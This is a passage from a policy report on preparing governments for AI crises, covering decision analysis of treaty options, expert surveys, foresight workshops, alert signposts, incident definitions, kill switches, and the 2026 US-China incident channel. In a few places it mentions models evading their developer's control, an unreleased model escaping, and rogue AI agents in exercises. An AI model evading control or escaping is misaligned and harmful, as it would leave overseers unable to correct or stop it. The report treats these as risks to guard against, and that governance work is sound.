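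This rule supports early work on many of CIGI's bets, including several that CIGI already describes as preparation. But preparing a measure is different from putting it into effect. Two governments can draft a moratorium, test ways of verifying it and agree on who would declare it without stopping any research. If they later decide they don't need it, they will have lost the negotiators' time and the money spent on the tests.

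### Measuring regret

An option can be useful in every scenario and still be far less useful than another option. Decision theorists call this difference "regret", which is the best score any option achieves in a scenario minus the option's own score. A cautious government can compare each option's largest regret across the scenarios and choose the option with the smallest.

Suppose a group of governments is considering three options. An alert protocol only requires its members to warn one another. A treaty would limit dangerous development, but takes effect only once every major power has joined. A coalition agreement starts with whichever governments are willing and lets others join later. The illustrative scores below run from 0 (useless) to 10 (excellent), with the regret in brackets.

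| Option | All major powers join | One stays out | Sudden incident | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert protocol | 4 (6) | 4 (2) | 6 (0) | 6 |
| Treaty needing every major power | 10 (0) | 1 (5) | 5 (1) | 5 |
| Coalition agreement open to later members | 7 (3) | 6 (0) | 6 (0) | 3 |

The coalition agreement does best by this measure. It is only 3 points worse than the treaty if everybody joins, while the treaty is 5 points behind if one power stays out. The alert protocol does worst, even though CIGI would probably call it a no-regret action because it is of some use in every scenario. A government that adopted only the protocol would miss the chance of a much stronger agreement if all the powers were willing.

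If the treaty scored 4 instead of 1 when one power stays out, its regret there would fall from 5 to 2. Its largest regret would then be 2, lower than the coalition agreement's 3. The treaty ranks first whenever that score is above 3.

So the recommendation depends on a score that somebody has to justify. The treaty might deserve a 1 if nothing in it could start without the holdout, or a 4 if the drafters staggered its start so that testing and alerts didn't have to wait for the major powers. An argument over the score is then an argument over the entry-into-force clause, which negotiators can change. The scores for a sudden incident also need justifying, because the treaty's 5 depends on who has joined by then.

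The preferred option also depends on the decision rule. With the treaty's score raised to 4, a government that looks only at the worst result would still choose the coalition agreement, which never scores below 6. One that gives the three scenarios equal weight would have no preference, since both options total 19.

Adding a bad option can also change how the others rank by regret. Suppose organisers add a secret deal with the absent power to the original options, and it scores 10 if that power stays out and 0 otherwise. Its largest regret is 10, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best score in the middle column from 6 to 10, which increases the treaty's largest regret from 5 to 9. The alert protocol's largest regret stays at 6, so it now beats the treaty. The coalition agreement still has the lowest, at 4, but organisers should check whether their result depends on an option that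 nobody supports.

Regret can be calculated without probabilities, so it suits scenarios that have none. A government willing to estimate probabilities can instead use them to compare the options' average scores. Excluding the sudden incident, the treaty scores 3 points more than the coalition agreement if everybody joins and 5 points less if one power stays out. Its average score is therefore higher only if the chance that everybody joins is above 5/8, or 62.5%. With the higher score, the treaty loses only 2 points when a power stays out, and the threshold falls to 40%.

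Organisers can make such a calculation reflect players' views more accurately by having each player score the options privately and give a reason before any discussion. They should then publish the range along with the average. If half the players give the treaty a 1 and half give it a 5, its average of 3 ties it with the coalition agreement, although no player thinks the two are tied.

### What experts want and what they expect

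A survey can show how far the best option is from the likely one. In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, usually to move them towards consensus. A Policy Delphi uses the same format to bring out disagreements and the reasons behind them, because policy questions often have no single correct answer.

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi on European AI governance between April and June 2024. They invited 203 experts, of whom 29 took part, with 22 in the first round and 19 in the second. The respondents came mainly from universities, think tanks and EU institutions. They rated how desirable and how probable each of a series of statements about the future was, on a scale from 1 to 5.

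| Statement | Average desirability | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust instruments of global AI governance exist by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU creates new ways for citizens to take part, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models | 3.33 | 2.68 |
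| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation | 1.67 | 4.18 |

The experts most wanted global governance but leaned slightly towards thinking it unlikely. They did expect regulatory gaps, the outcome they wanted least. Ojanen and colleagues call this mismatch the desirability-probability gap. They attribute it partly to the difficulty of making law as fast as AI develops, and partly to talk of an AI race, which makes restraint look like falling behind.

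The answers also help in deciding who should carry out a policy option and how to fund it. When asked what would keep EU regulation of AI up to date, respondents rated sufficient resources for enforcement authorities highest, at an average of 4.44 out of 5. A technology-neutral definition of AI scored 3.61, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision, scored 3.39. These ratings suggest that an option is incomplete if it creates a new rule without funding its enforcement. For global cooperation, respondents rated technical standards bodies (3.63) and international agreements (3.58) well above broad cooperation through the UN (2.79).

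The panel was small and had only three respondents from industry, which may explain some of its enthusiasm for regulation. The survey also departed from the usual procedure, because Ojanen and colleagues didn't show respondents the full first-round results and 7 of the 19 people in the second round were new. It can therefore show what experts believed in spring 2024, but not whether they would have changed their minds after reading one another's reasons.

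Some options that experts want but don't expect are worth keeping. If ten governments each abandon a treaty because they think the others will, the forecast comes true even though none of them opposed the treaty. Asking why an option is improbable is more useful than dropping it, because the answer can suggest a specific action with a budget and someone responsible for it. If the obstacle is verification, for example, one government could fund a trial of inspection methods.

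### Working backwards with history

Backcasting starts from a desired future and works backwards, but people tend to imagine a future much like the present. At a workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to current decisions, tried to use historical examples to help participants imagine a wider range of futures.

Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025), in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, describe the day. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. They worked in two groups, each with its own vision of 2045:

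- In *Rising Choir*, an open-source AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people and lets them decide matters from local drinking fountains to international treaties. The world economy has grown twentyfold.
- In *The Singularis*, people with AI implants and people without them live together in harmony, and everybody works about ten hours a week.

In the morning, participants imagined they had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how AI had come to do so much good. A journalist who covers AI interviewed each group's spokesperson as if for the book's launch. Over lunch, historians presented three cases from the industrial era: machines that displaced workers, the booms and crashes that followed technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups then revised their accounts.

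In the morning, the *Singularis* group found a believable path in which patients with chronic illnesses would ask for AI implants as treatment, regulators would approve them, and the treatments would gradually give people abilities beyond normal health. An important decision on this path is where medical regulators draw the line between treatment and enhancement. The *Rising Choir* group spent more time doubting its scenario. Its doubts about the economy were reasonable, since twentyfold growth over twenty years would mean about 16% a year.

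After the history session, participants discussed institutions. The *Rising Choir* group considered how institutions built in the twentieth century might need to change. The *Singularis* group concluded that governments need more flexible regulation but lack the expertise for it, because few people outside the large technology companies can give them up-to-date technical advice. In the final discussion, participants suggested that governments might one day regulate AI services as essential utilities, and saw a need for new approaches to antitrust and for multilateral cooperation.

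Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases helped to widen the discussion. That is plausible, but they didn't formally evaluate the effect, and the groups might have moved on from criticising their scenarios after lunch even without the cases. They suggest comparing workshops with and without the cases and surveying participants before and after. Participants also drew different lessons from the same history. Some said that regulation had killed innovation on the railways, while others blamed the unions.

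The results are still themes and need the same treatment as RAND's notes. "More flexible regulation," for example, has no owner or cost. It could be rewritten as "The regulator will hire 30 AI specialists by next year, at salaries that can compete with industry," which has both and which a finance minister can accept or reject. Lempert and colleagues propose a series of workshops in which participants suggest policies, researchers examine them, and everybody meets again to discuss the findings. The period between meetings would be a good time to work out the costs.

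### Signposts

A government that has prepared a policy for a particular scenario still needs to know when to act on it. A signpost is an observable event or measurement that shows which scenario the world is moving towards. It becomes a trigger once somebody has agreed to act when it appears. According to CIGI's summary, participants in Ottawa recommended international monitoring of AI capabilities with concrete metrics and response triggers.

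RAND describes each crisis in its AGI exercises as a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI. Crises can serve as signposts in an exercise, but a government would want one that appears well before an event like the scenario's 26 deaths in Los Angeles. CIGI offers earlier signposts for the pace of AI research, in which AI automates tasks that take an engineer an hour, then tasks that take a day, and then the whole job of a top researcher. A threshold that triggers a policy should be above what AI can already do, or it will be met as soon as it is set.

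One reason to count incidents is that the data already exist. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses machine learning to find and classify incidents in international news reports. Perset and colleagues acknowledged in February 2025 that the monitor relied entirely on the media, so its data were probably incomplete and unrepresentative. A count based on news reports can rise simply because more journalists are writing about AI, and it can miss incidents that companies have kept quiet. The OECD planned to add reports from the public, court rulings and decisions by oversight bodies.

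For the alert system, a better signpost would show whether an absent power is still willing to talk. Its government may describe itself as friendly long after its officials have stopped answering. The members could find out with a test message:

| Part of the signpost | Example |
|---|---|
| What to observe | The absent power's reply to an unannounced test message, which the members send to its duty officer once a quarter |
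| Threshold | No reply within 24 hours on two tests in a row |
| Who watches | The government that runs the alert system |
| What happens then | The members meet within 14 days to activate direct contacts with the absent power's AI companies |
| When to stand down | The duty officer answers two tests in a row |

Requiring two missed tests in a row makes false alarms less likely. Suppose a friendly government accidentally misses one test in ten, and each miss is independent. If one miss triggered the alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of four tests would be about 34%. Requiring two in a row cuts that to about 3%, but it also delays the response. If the absent power stops answering, the members will take three to six months to reach the threshold. Monthly tests would shorten that to one or two months, but raise the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 10%.

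The members would therefore have to negotiate the company contacts before the signpost appears, since an incident could happen while they are still waiting for the second test. The action should also be mild, in case it is triggered by mistake. If the duty officer was only on holiday, a meeting and a few telephone calls would do little harm, but automatic sanctions could turn a missed message into a real dispute.

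## Which options have come out, and what became of them

Seven options keep coming up in published work on AI crises: emergency channels between governments, incident reporting, faster attribution, crisis powers for AI safety and security institutes, ways to stop a system, treaty texts drafted in advance, and agreements that others can join later. Participants in exercises asked for several of these. Others come mainly from people who studied or discussed crises rather than rehearsing one.

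Chatham House's March 2026 paper draws on desk research and interviews with crisis specialists to compare the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. The Future Society, a nonprofit, published *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* in February 2026. It summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts in London on 4 December 2025. The experts came from 12 countries and included people from AI institutes, leading AI companies and the OECD. The recommendations had notable support in the discussion, but the group did not formally agree on them.

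| Option | Exercises that produced it | Desk research and expert discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency channels between governments | Robot Insurgency (all four groups wanted one to China); Dalian; the Council on Foreign Relations and RAND session in Washington | Chatham House |
| Incident reporting | FlowGPT (developers report to their government); CIGI's Ottawa workshop (governments monitor incidents) | The Future Society; Chatham House |
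| Faster attribution | Robot Insurgency (all four groups) | Chatham House |
| Crisis powers for institutes | Not directly, though FlowGPT players wanted independent experts who could evaluate a model | Chatham House |
| Means of stopping a system | Robot Insurgency (two groups discussed built-in switches) | Chatham House; The Future Society |
| Treaty texts prepared in advance | Not directly, though FlowGPT players wanted multilateral arrangements that can start quickly | Chatham House |
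| Agreements open to later members | CIGI's report on the Ottawa workshop | Not a main recommendation of either work |

Players never asked for a draft treaty, which isn't surprising. With an hour to deal with rogue robots, they would notice that they couldn't reach Beijing, but not that a treaty lacked an amendment clause. An organiser who wants to learn about treaties could add a turn set six months after the attack in which players negotiate one.

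### A treaty text prepared in advance

Governments often draft agreements years before they can get others to sign. Chatham House gives the example of the Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer to a group of gases called HFCs. Countries agreed on it in 2016, years after an American-led draft was ready. No sudden disaster brought them together, so the case is better evidence for preparing a draft than for waiting for a crisis.

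Chatham House says that three things have to be in place for an AI text to work the same way:

- States agree on the core beforehand, including the scope, the main duties, the vocabulary and, in general terms, how to handle compliance.
- The rest comes in modules, so that governments can choose the ones that fit the crisis and amend them later.
- Existing bodies do much of the monitoring and enforcement, because new ones take time to build.

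The hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty members give up, can wait until governments approve the text. This lets a government help with the drafting without committing itself. Chatham House doesn't supply a draft, but one for incidents that cross borders might look like this:

| Part | What negotiators settle now | What they leave for the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Incidents in one member state that could harm people or networks in another | Whether to include military systems |
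| Core duties | Warn the other members within 24 hours, preserve the system's logs, and name an official who can answer questions | The deadline for a full report |
| Finance module | The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, calls the supervisors together | Limits on particular AI services that banks use |
| Biology module | Members tell the World Health Organization (WHO) if a model has helped somebody design a dangerous pathogen | Restrictions on that model |
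| Stopping a system | A standard form for asking another member to suspend a model or disconnect a server | Whether the other member must comply |
| Membership | Any state may join, and two-thirds of the members can amend a module | Contributions and penalties |

The last column contains most of what governments would dispute. If an agent is attacking Brazilian hospitals from servers in Ireland, Brazil mainly needs to know whether Ireland must comply. The negotiators postponed that question, among others. But the two governments would be arguing only about that, because the definitions, the form and the contact list would already be settled.

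No clause can make a government sign the treaty, which is a political decision. But once the treaty is in force, some duties can start automatically when somebody crosses a "red line", an agreed limit on unacceptable risk. In Chatham House's example, using AI to design biological weapons would activate a protocol for reporting the threat.

The wording of the red line matters a great deal. The Future Society lists the definitions of an AI incident used in existing laws and frameworks, and these definitions differ on whether harm must already have happened. The last two columns below show how four of them apply to events from 2026. The answers are judgements, not legal rulings.

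| Definition | What has to happen | OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | AI finds weaknesses in cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Serious incident" (EU AI Act) | An event causes death, serious damage, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if the damage was serious | No |
| "Critical safety incident" (California's SB 53) | A model causes or enables severe harm, or evades its developer's control | Probably | Probably not |
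| "AI incident" (OECD) | An AI system directly or indirectly causes harm | Probably | Not yet |
| "AI hazard" (OECD) | An AI system could plausibly lead to an incident | Yes | Yes |

The hazard definition covers both events, but it would also cover many others, because almost any capable model could plausibly lead to harm. The Future Society proposes mandatory reporting for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses and early warning signs. Reporting the cryptography discovery would have been voluntary under this proposal, so a treaty would need a separate duty to report such discoveries in confidence.

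Chatham House wants each country to have emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set in advance. A government could then demand data quickly, restrict an AI system temporarily and activate its international channels. Courts and transparency rules would limit these powers.

The past crises Chatham House examined suggest that automatic triggers work between countries when they depend on a measure agreed beforehand. Since the financial crisis, regulators have scored the world's largest banks using such a measure, and anyone with the data can calculate the scores. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. By contrast, WHO's declaration of a COVID-19 emergency in January 2020 was a judgement, and governments went on to follow very different policies.

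Automatic activation therefore suits duties that are easy to carry out and depend on something members can check, such as sharing warnings and logs. Suspending a model that millions of people use is disruptive, and governments will want to decide that themselves. In the draft above, any three of the ten members' institutes could certify that somebody had crossed a red line. The members would then have to share logs for 72 hours, while each government decided under its own laws whether to suspend the model.

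Requiring three institutes to certify a breach protects against false alarms. Suppose that in an ambiguous case each of the ten institutes has a 10% chance of wrongly certifying a breach, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 65%, but the chance that at least three do is only 7%. The real figure would be higher than 7%, because the institutes would probably be looking at the same misleading evidence.

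### Institutes with crisis powers, and how to stop a system

Chatham House wants AI safety and security institutes to have a formal role in crisis response as well as research. They would also form cross-border rapid-response teams, starting with countries that already share intelligence. The idea draws partly on the WannaCry cyberattack, when Britain's new cyber agency, the NCSC, could coordinate the national response because of its technical credibility.

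The Future Society identifies a difficulty with going much further. The institutes need companies' consent to test unreleased models, and a company might refuse if the institute could also punish it. Enforcement is therefore left to regulators, who often lack the institutes' expertise. The Future Society proposes keeping testing and enforcement separate, with formal links between them.

The proposals are compatible if an institute's crisis power is limited to finding out what is happening. For example, it could have the right to examine a model during a declared emergency, while only a regulator could order the company to suspend the model. Even this limited right might make companies more guarded before an emergency. An exercise could test that by telling only one of two similar groups about the right, then comparing how much the players representing companies share with the institute before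 the crisis.

Circuit breakers and kill switches are two different ways to stop a system. A circuit breaker interrupts a system automatically when the system meets a set condition. In Chatham House's example, the condition is that a model solves the main technical problem preventing somebody from carrying out a biochemical attack. The Future Society compares circuit breakers to the rules that halt trading on financial markets when prices swing wildly. A kill switch shuts down or pauses the system immediately, usually when somebody decides to use it.

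The circuit breaker saves time because it requires no decision during the crisis, but it catches only problems its designers anticipated. A kill switch can handle an unanticipated problem if someone with the authority to use it notices in time. Neither helps much once a third party is running a modified copy of an open-weight model.

People also need to practise using these tools. The Future Society says that many organisations have untested response plans, while aviation and nuclear safety rules make simulated emergencies routine. Staff may have forgotten their training, or advances in AI may have made it out of date. The Future Society wants developers of high-risk systems to show before release that they can respond to an incident, and wants regulators to run tabletop exercises with them.

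Attributing incidents requires similar preparation. According to The Future Society, investigators often can't tell which AI system was involved in an incident, how it was modified or where else it is running. It recommends a public register of AI systems in high-stakes uses, and that regulators have confidential records of how developers use their most powerful models internally. An unreleased model that escaped would appear only in the confidential records.

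### The line between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up an emergency channel. This is the clearest case of governments adopting an option that players had asked for.

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found it uninterested. That changed after Anthropic introduced Mythos, which alarmed both governments. Before Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, officials quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel.

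On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent announced afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The proposal left out chip export controls, and China had not yet said whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Omitting export controls probably made agreement easier, because the two governments disagree sharply about them.

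Both governments had confirmed the channel by 26 September, at the end of a summit in Washington. They also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). But Kelly and colleagues point out that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement as promising a channel for "SI incidents", meaning super intelligence, and the Chinese government's as promising one for "AI incidents". The two phrases may mean the same thing, since Trump dislikes the term AI and has proposed replacing it with "super intelligence". But if the White House meant only the most advanced systems, an American duty officer might not report a failure that a Chinese counterpart would expect to hear about.

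By mid-November the channel was still under development. The governments also planned to exchange good practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the next round of their AI dialogue as due that month.

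Exercises are a good way to work out missing details like these. The two governments could send each other fictional alerts and compare how they would have responded. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina has proposed joint or parallel scenario exercises, as well as a communication mechanism for AI incidents.

### Did the exercises lead to any of this?

A link between an exercise and a government's decision is documented if an official or organiser has said, or it is stated in a government paper, that the results influenced the decision. A link is merely plausible if there is no such statement, but the exercise came first and somebody could have passed its ideas on to the decision-makers. None of the following links is documented.

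| What governments did | Earlier exercise with a similar option | What else may explain it | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China agreed on an incident line (September 2026) | Robot Insurgency, 2025 | Alarm over Mythos; the Geneva talks of 2024 | Plausible |
| Signatories of the Paris Call promised shared alerts (November 2026) | CIGI's Ottawa workshop, March 2025 | The Hugging Face breach; the September appeal | Plausible |
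| Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (November 2026) | CIGI's Ottawa workshop, March 2025 | An American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in 2024 | Plausible, but weak |
| The international network of institutes changed its name (by February 2026) | None that asked for it | A focus on measurement and research | None apparent |

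The incident line could easily have come about without the exercises, though they may have made officials more receptive to it, since RAND runs its AGI games with American policymakers. Hotlines are an old idea, and this one could also have come through the unofficial dialogue on AI in national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University had led for seven years by the time Brookings published *The Beijing Brief* (2026). The reporting from May also gives a specific cause, Mythos, that has nothing to do with an exercise.

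Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted the Ottawa workshop, which produced the option of monitoring incidents, and Canada signed the Paris Call 20 months later. But in between, a real breach and an appeal by 20 countries' leaders had drawn attention to incident reporting, so the workshop's influence was probably small. The Paris Call's promise to share alerts is modest, since it sets no deadline for doing so.

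After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced their understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). CIGI's no-regret list had included limits on AI in key military decisions. The idea predates that list, since Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Society.

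The change to the institutes seems to go against what Chatham House wants. By February 2026 their network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to The Future Society. The new name drops "safety" and suggests a scientific role rather than an emergency one. Renaming the network doesn't change any institute's legal powers or add a crisis role. The closest thing to a crisis power is the European Commission's authority to restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. European lawmakers adopted that in 2024, before the Ottawa workshop and Robot Insurgency, so neither can have inspired it.

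Some options may have been adopted without the public knowing. Governments rarely publish the treaty texts they keep in reserve, and an official who takes an idea from a session under the Chatham House Rule can't say who suggested it. Organisers could ask participants a year later whether they had used anything from the exercise, and publish the answers without names.

### Deadlock and foresight

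Chatham House argues that AI governance has stalled because the main powers want different things, not because anyone lacks foresight. If this is right, the case for foresight exercises is weaker, because better scenarios don't change what countries want. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to accept constraints by treaty. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Many developing countries care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it.

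Recent events support this view. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The history of the incident line also supports it. The incoming administration had been told about the earlier dialogue and disregarded it, then changed its mind when a new model frightened it.

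The best reply also comes from Chatham House's research. A crisis can briefly make governments willing to accept what they had refused, and they tend to use whatever is already available. In 2008 they had central banks, finance ministries and the G20. They turned an existing body, the Financial Stability Forum, into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on tougher capital rules for banks. Interest in reform fades as attention moves elsewhere, so speed matters. If governments stay willing for only 12 months, they will not finish a treaty that takes 18 months to negotiate, but they can if they have already done ten months of the work and need only eight more.

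The WannaCry attack had different results in Britain and internationally because preparation was uneven. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain had a cyber agency that could help to coordinate the response, and it later centralised its handling of cyber crises. Internationally, the attack helped to clarify which targets states should leave alone, but it produced few new arrangements because no institution had the jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. The size of a disaster doesn't determine what governments build after it, since COVID-19 did far more harm, with more than seven million officially recorded deaths, and still produced few lasting arrangements for similar threats.

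The three cases can't show that preparation caused the different results. In 2008 the major economies all suffered at once and broadly understood why, whereas governments argued about where COVID-19 had come from and whom to blame. Those differences might have produced the same results even if the institutions had been equally strong. Chernobyl, which Chatham House mentions more briefly, is better evidence that preparation helps. The harm was very unequal, and the Cold War was still going on. Yet within about five months of the accident in April 1986, governments had adopted one convention on early notification and another on assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which gave the negotiators a starting point.

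The incident line also took about five months, from the alarm over Mythos in April to the announcement in September. Governments again chose something familiar, which fits the reply to the deadlock argument. But they produced binding texts in 1986 and just a sentence or two in 2026, leaving the staffing and thresholds for later. Many people had recommended a hotline, but the two governments apparently had no agreed rules ready for running one.

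Those who prepare also gain power. After 2008, developing countries had little say in financial rules that affected them, partly because rich countries dominated the bodies that wrote the rules. The same could happen if a few allies draft the AI texts alone. Chatham House wants international institutions to help poorer countries prepare, and sees a role for middle powers as neutral hosts and holders of important parts of the supply chain.

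Chatham House calls its approach "explicitly second-best", because agreeing before anything goes wrong would be better. The ten governments with the alert system can partly do both by running it now among themselves and drafting the terms on which the absent power could join, including the first duties it would have to accept and the officials it would have to name. The drafting would take their lawyers a few months, which would be wasted if that power never changed its mind.

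## How far the results can be trusted

An exercise can seem to show that its participants learned something, that an institution has a weakness, or that real governments would act as the players did. A government that acts on an exercise, for example by paying lawyers to draft terms for an absent power, may be relying on any of these conclusions. Good evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

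### What each claim needs

To show that participants learned something, organisers have to test them before and after the session, because a feedback form shows only whether they found it worthwhile. They also need a comparison group, because officials who spend an afternoon discussing AI will probably learn something even without a scenario. They should test both groups again months later, since learning that fades within a week won't help in a crisis.

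A single run can reveal a weakness if somebody checks it outside the room. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency couldn't say which robots to switch off. The government may have had no list of them, or the players may not have known of one. A few calls to the right department would settle that. But even if players cope well, the real institution may still fail, because the organisers may have given the players information that officials would lack.

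The claim about how real governments would act is the hardest to support, because testing it requires cases in which officials faced much the same choice. The older research on role-play had such cases, but there are none yet for an AI treaty. An organiser can partly test the claim by asking players to predict what particular governments will do over the next year, then checking the predictions a year later.

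### Experiments on scenario planning

The evidence that scenario planning works is thin. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies that evaluated scenario work and still called for research on a broader evidence base. According to Frith and Tapinos (2020), most of the literature describes how to plan with scenarios and asserts that it helps, but rarely shows which step leads to which outcome. Organisers therefore can't use it to decide whether to spend their budget on better narratives or longer discussions. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2023) uses scenario planning as its example of a method that needs more experiments.

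A few experiments have tested how scenario planning affects judgment. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier ones, all with students. Business students became less sure of their forecasts after using scenarios in one experiment, while psychology undergraduates became more sure of theirs in another. In the third, by Meissner and Wulf (2013), scenario planning reduced framing bias among 252 graduate management students. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Phadnis and colleagues also mention a field study in which companies that used scenarios grew faster and made more profit, but they point out that stronger companies may be more likely to use scenarios.

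Phadnis and colleagues tested working experts instead. At three American transport bodies, planners, freight executives and others judged which roads, railways and ports deserved investment over the next 30 years. They gave their opinions before seeing any scenario and again after working through one or more.

Many experts changed their minds after considering several scenarios. At an ocean port, they revised 198 of 285 judgements, changing either their recommendation or how sure they were of it, but their average confidence hardly moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%. At a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible way of investing fell from 65% to 50%, as some experts came to prefer options that committed less money to specific projects.

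For AI exercises, the direction of the changes matters more. When the port's experts changed their minds after a single scenario, they mostly became more favourable to investments their group had found useful in it (39 of 62 changed judgements) and less favourable to those it had found wasteful (48 of 70). This is partly circular, because the same experts had voted on which investments were useful or wasteful. Still, it suggests that whoever chooses the scenario influences the advice. Officials who attend a session on rogue AI, for example, would probably come back wanting defences against it, whether or not it is the most likely danger.

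After one scenario, people changed 37% of the judgements they had started out certain about, compared with 71% of all judgements. An exercise may therefore have the least effect on the officials who most need to reconsider.

The workshops had no control group, so some of the changes may have come from talking to colleagues or from answering the same questions again. Phadnis and colleagues also don't know how long the changes last. Abdelwahed and colleagues sum up the wider research as mixed on whether scenario planning counters bias, which seems fair.

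### When probabilities add up to more than one

Scenarios can also make judgement worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political and economic experts for almost 20 years and found that they were barely more accurate than giving every outcome an equal chance. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, describes what happened when some of these experts took part in a scenario exercise about whether Canada would break up.

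On the basic question, the experts' probabilities added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then split the outcomes into detailed combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony between the two sides. The experts' probabilities for these combinations added up to 1.58 on average.

Tetlock distinguishes "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, from "foxes", who combine many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but in this exercise their probabilities added up to 2.09. Even after the foxes scaled the figures back to 1, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

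Anyone planning for the alert system could make the same mistake. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the largest member leaves. A colleague then asks for separate estimates of a departure caused mainly by an election, a trade dispute, a leaked secret or an unwelcome inspection. Each story sounds plausible, so the official gives each 5%. The total is now 20%, although nothing has made a departure more likely.

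Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, report that experts with strong theoretical commitments ("hedgehogs") were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently. A vivid scenario may therefore leave the most committed participants unmoved while leading open-minded ones to believe too much.

Training seems to help. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. The scenario training took about 45 minutes. It taught volunteers to consider more futures and warned them against probabilities that add up to more than 1. The probability training covered, for example, how to start from the frequency of similar events in the past.

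Scenario training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), untrained volunteers working alone scored 0.44 in the first week of a question, compared with 0.41 after scenario training and 0.40 after probability training. These gains are small, and the questions stayed open for only about three months on average, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts for 2030. But an organiser who wants probabilities from participants could easily give the same warning, and ask for the overall figure before anybody hears the details.

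### Four runs and forty-three

A finding that all four groups did the same thing is less firm than it sounds, because it is compatible with a behaviour that only about 40% of such groups would show. Suppose the runs were independent and each had the same probability *p* of producing the behaviour. The probability of seeing it in all four would be *p*⁴. If *p* were 40%, that would be about 2.6%, just above the 2.5% cutoff that sets the lower end of a conventional 95% confidence interval.

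For *n* runs, the lowest compatible rate is the *n*th root of 0.025.

| Runs, all showing the behaviour | Lowest compatible true rate | An exercise with that many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | The shipping exercise in Dalian |
| 3 | 29% | FlowGPT |
| 4 | 40% | Robot Insurgency |
| 10 | 69% | Viral Uplift |
| 43 | 92% | *Intelligence Rising* |

The same calculation applies to outcomes that were never observed. In *Intelligence Rising*, no team delayed a finished AI system because of immediate safety concerns. Even if all 43 games had offered that choice, delays could still occur in up to 8% of such games.

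The range is much wider when one group differs from the rest. Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised telecommunications. The share of all such groups that would notice this could be anywhere from under 1% to about 81%. This uncertainty hardly matters to a government looking for weaknesses, because whether the point is correct doesn't depend on how many people think of it.

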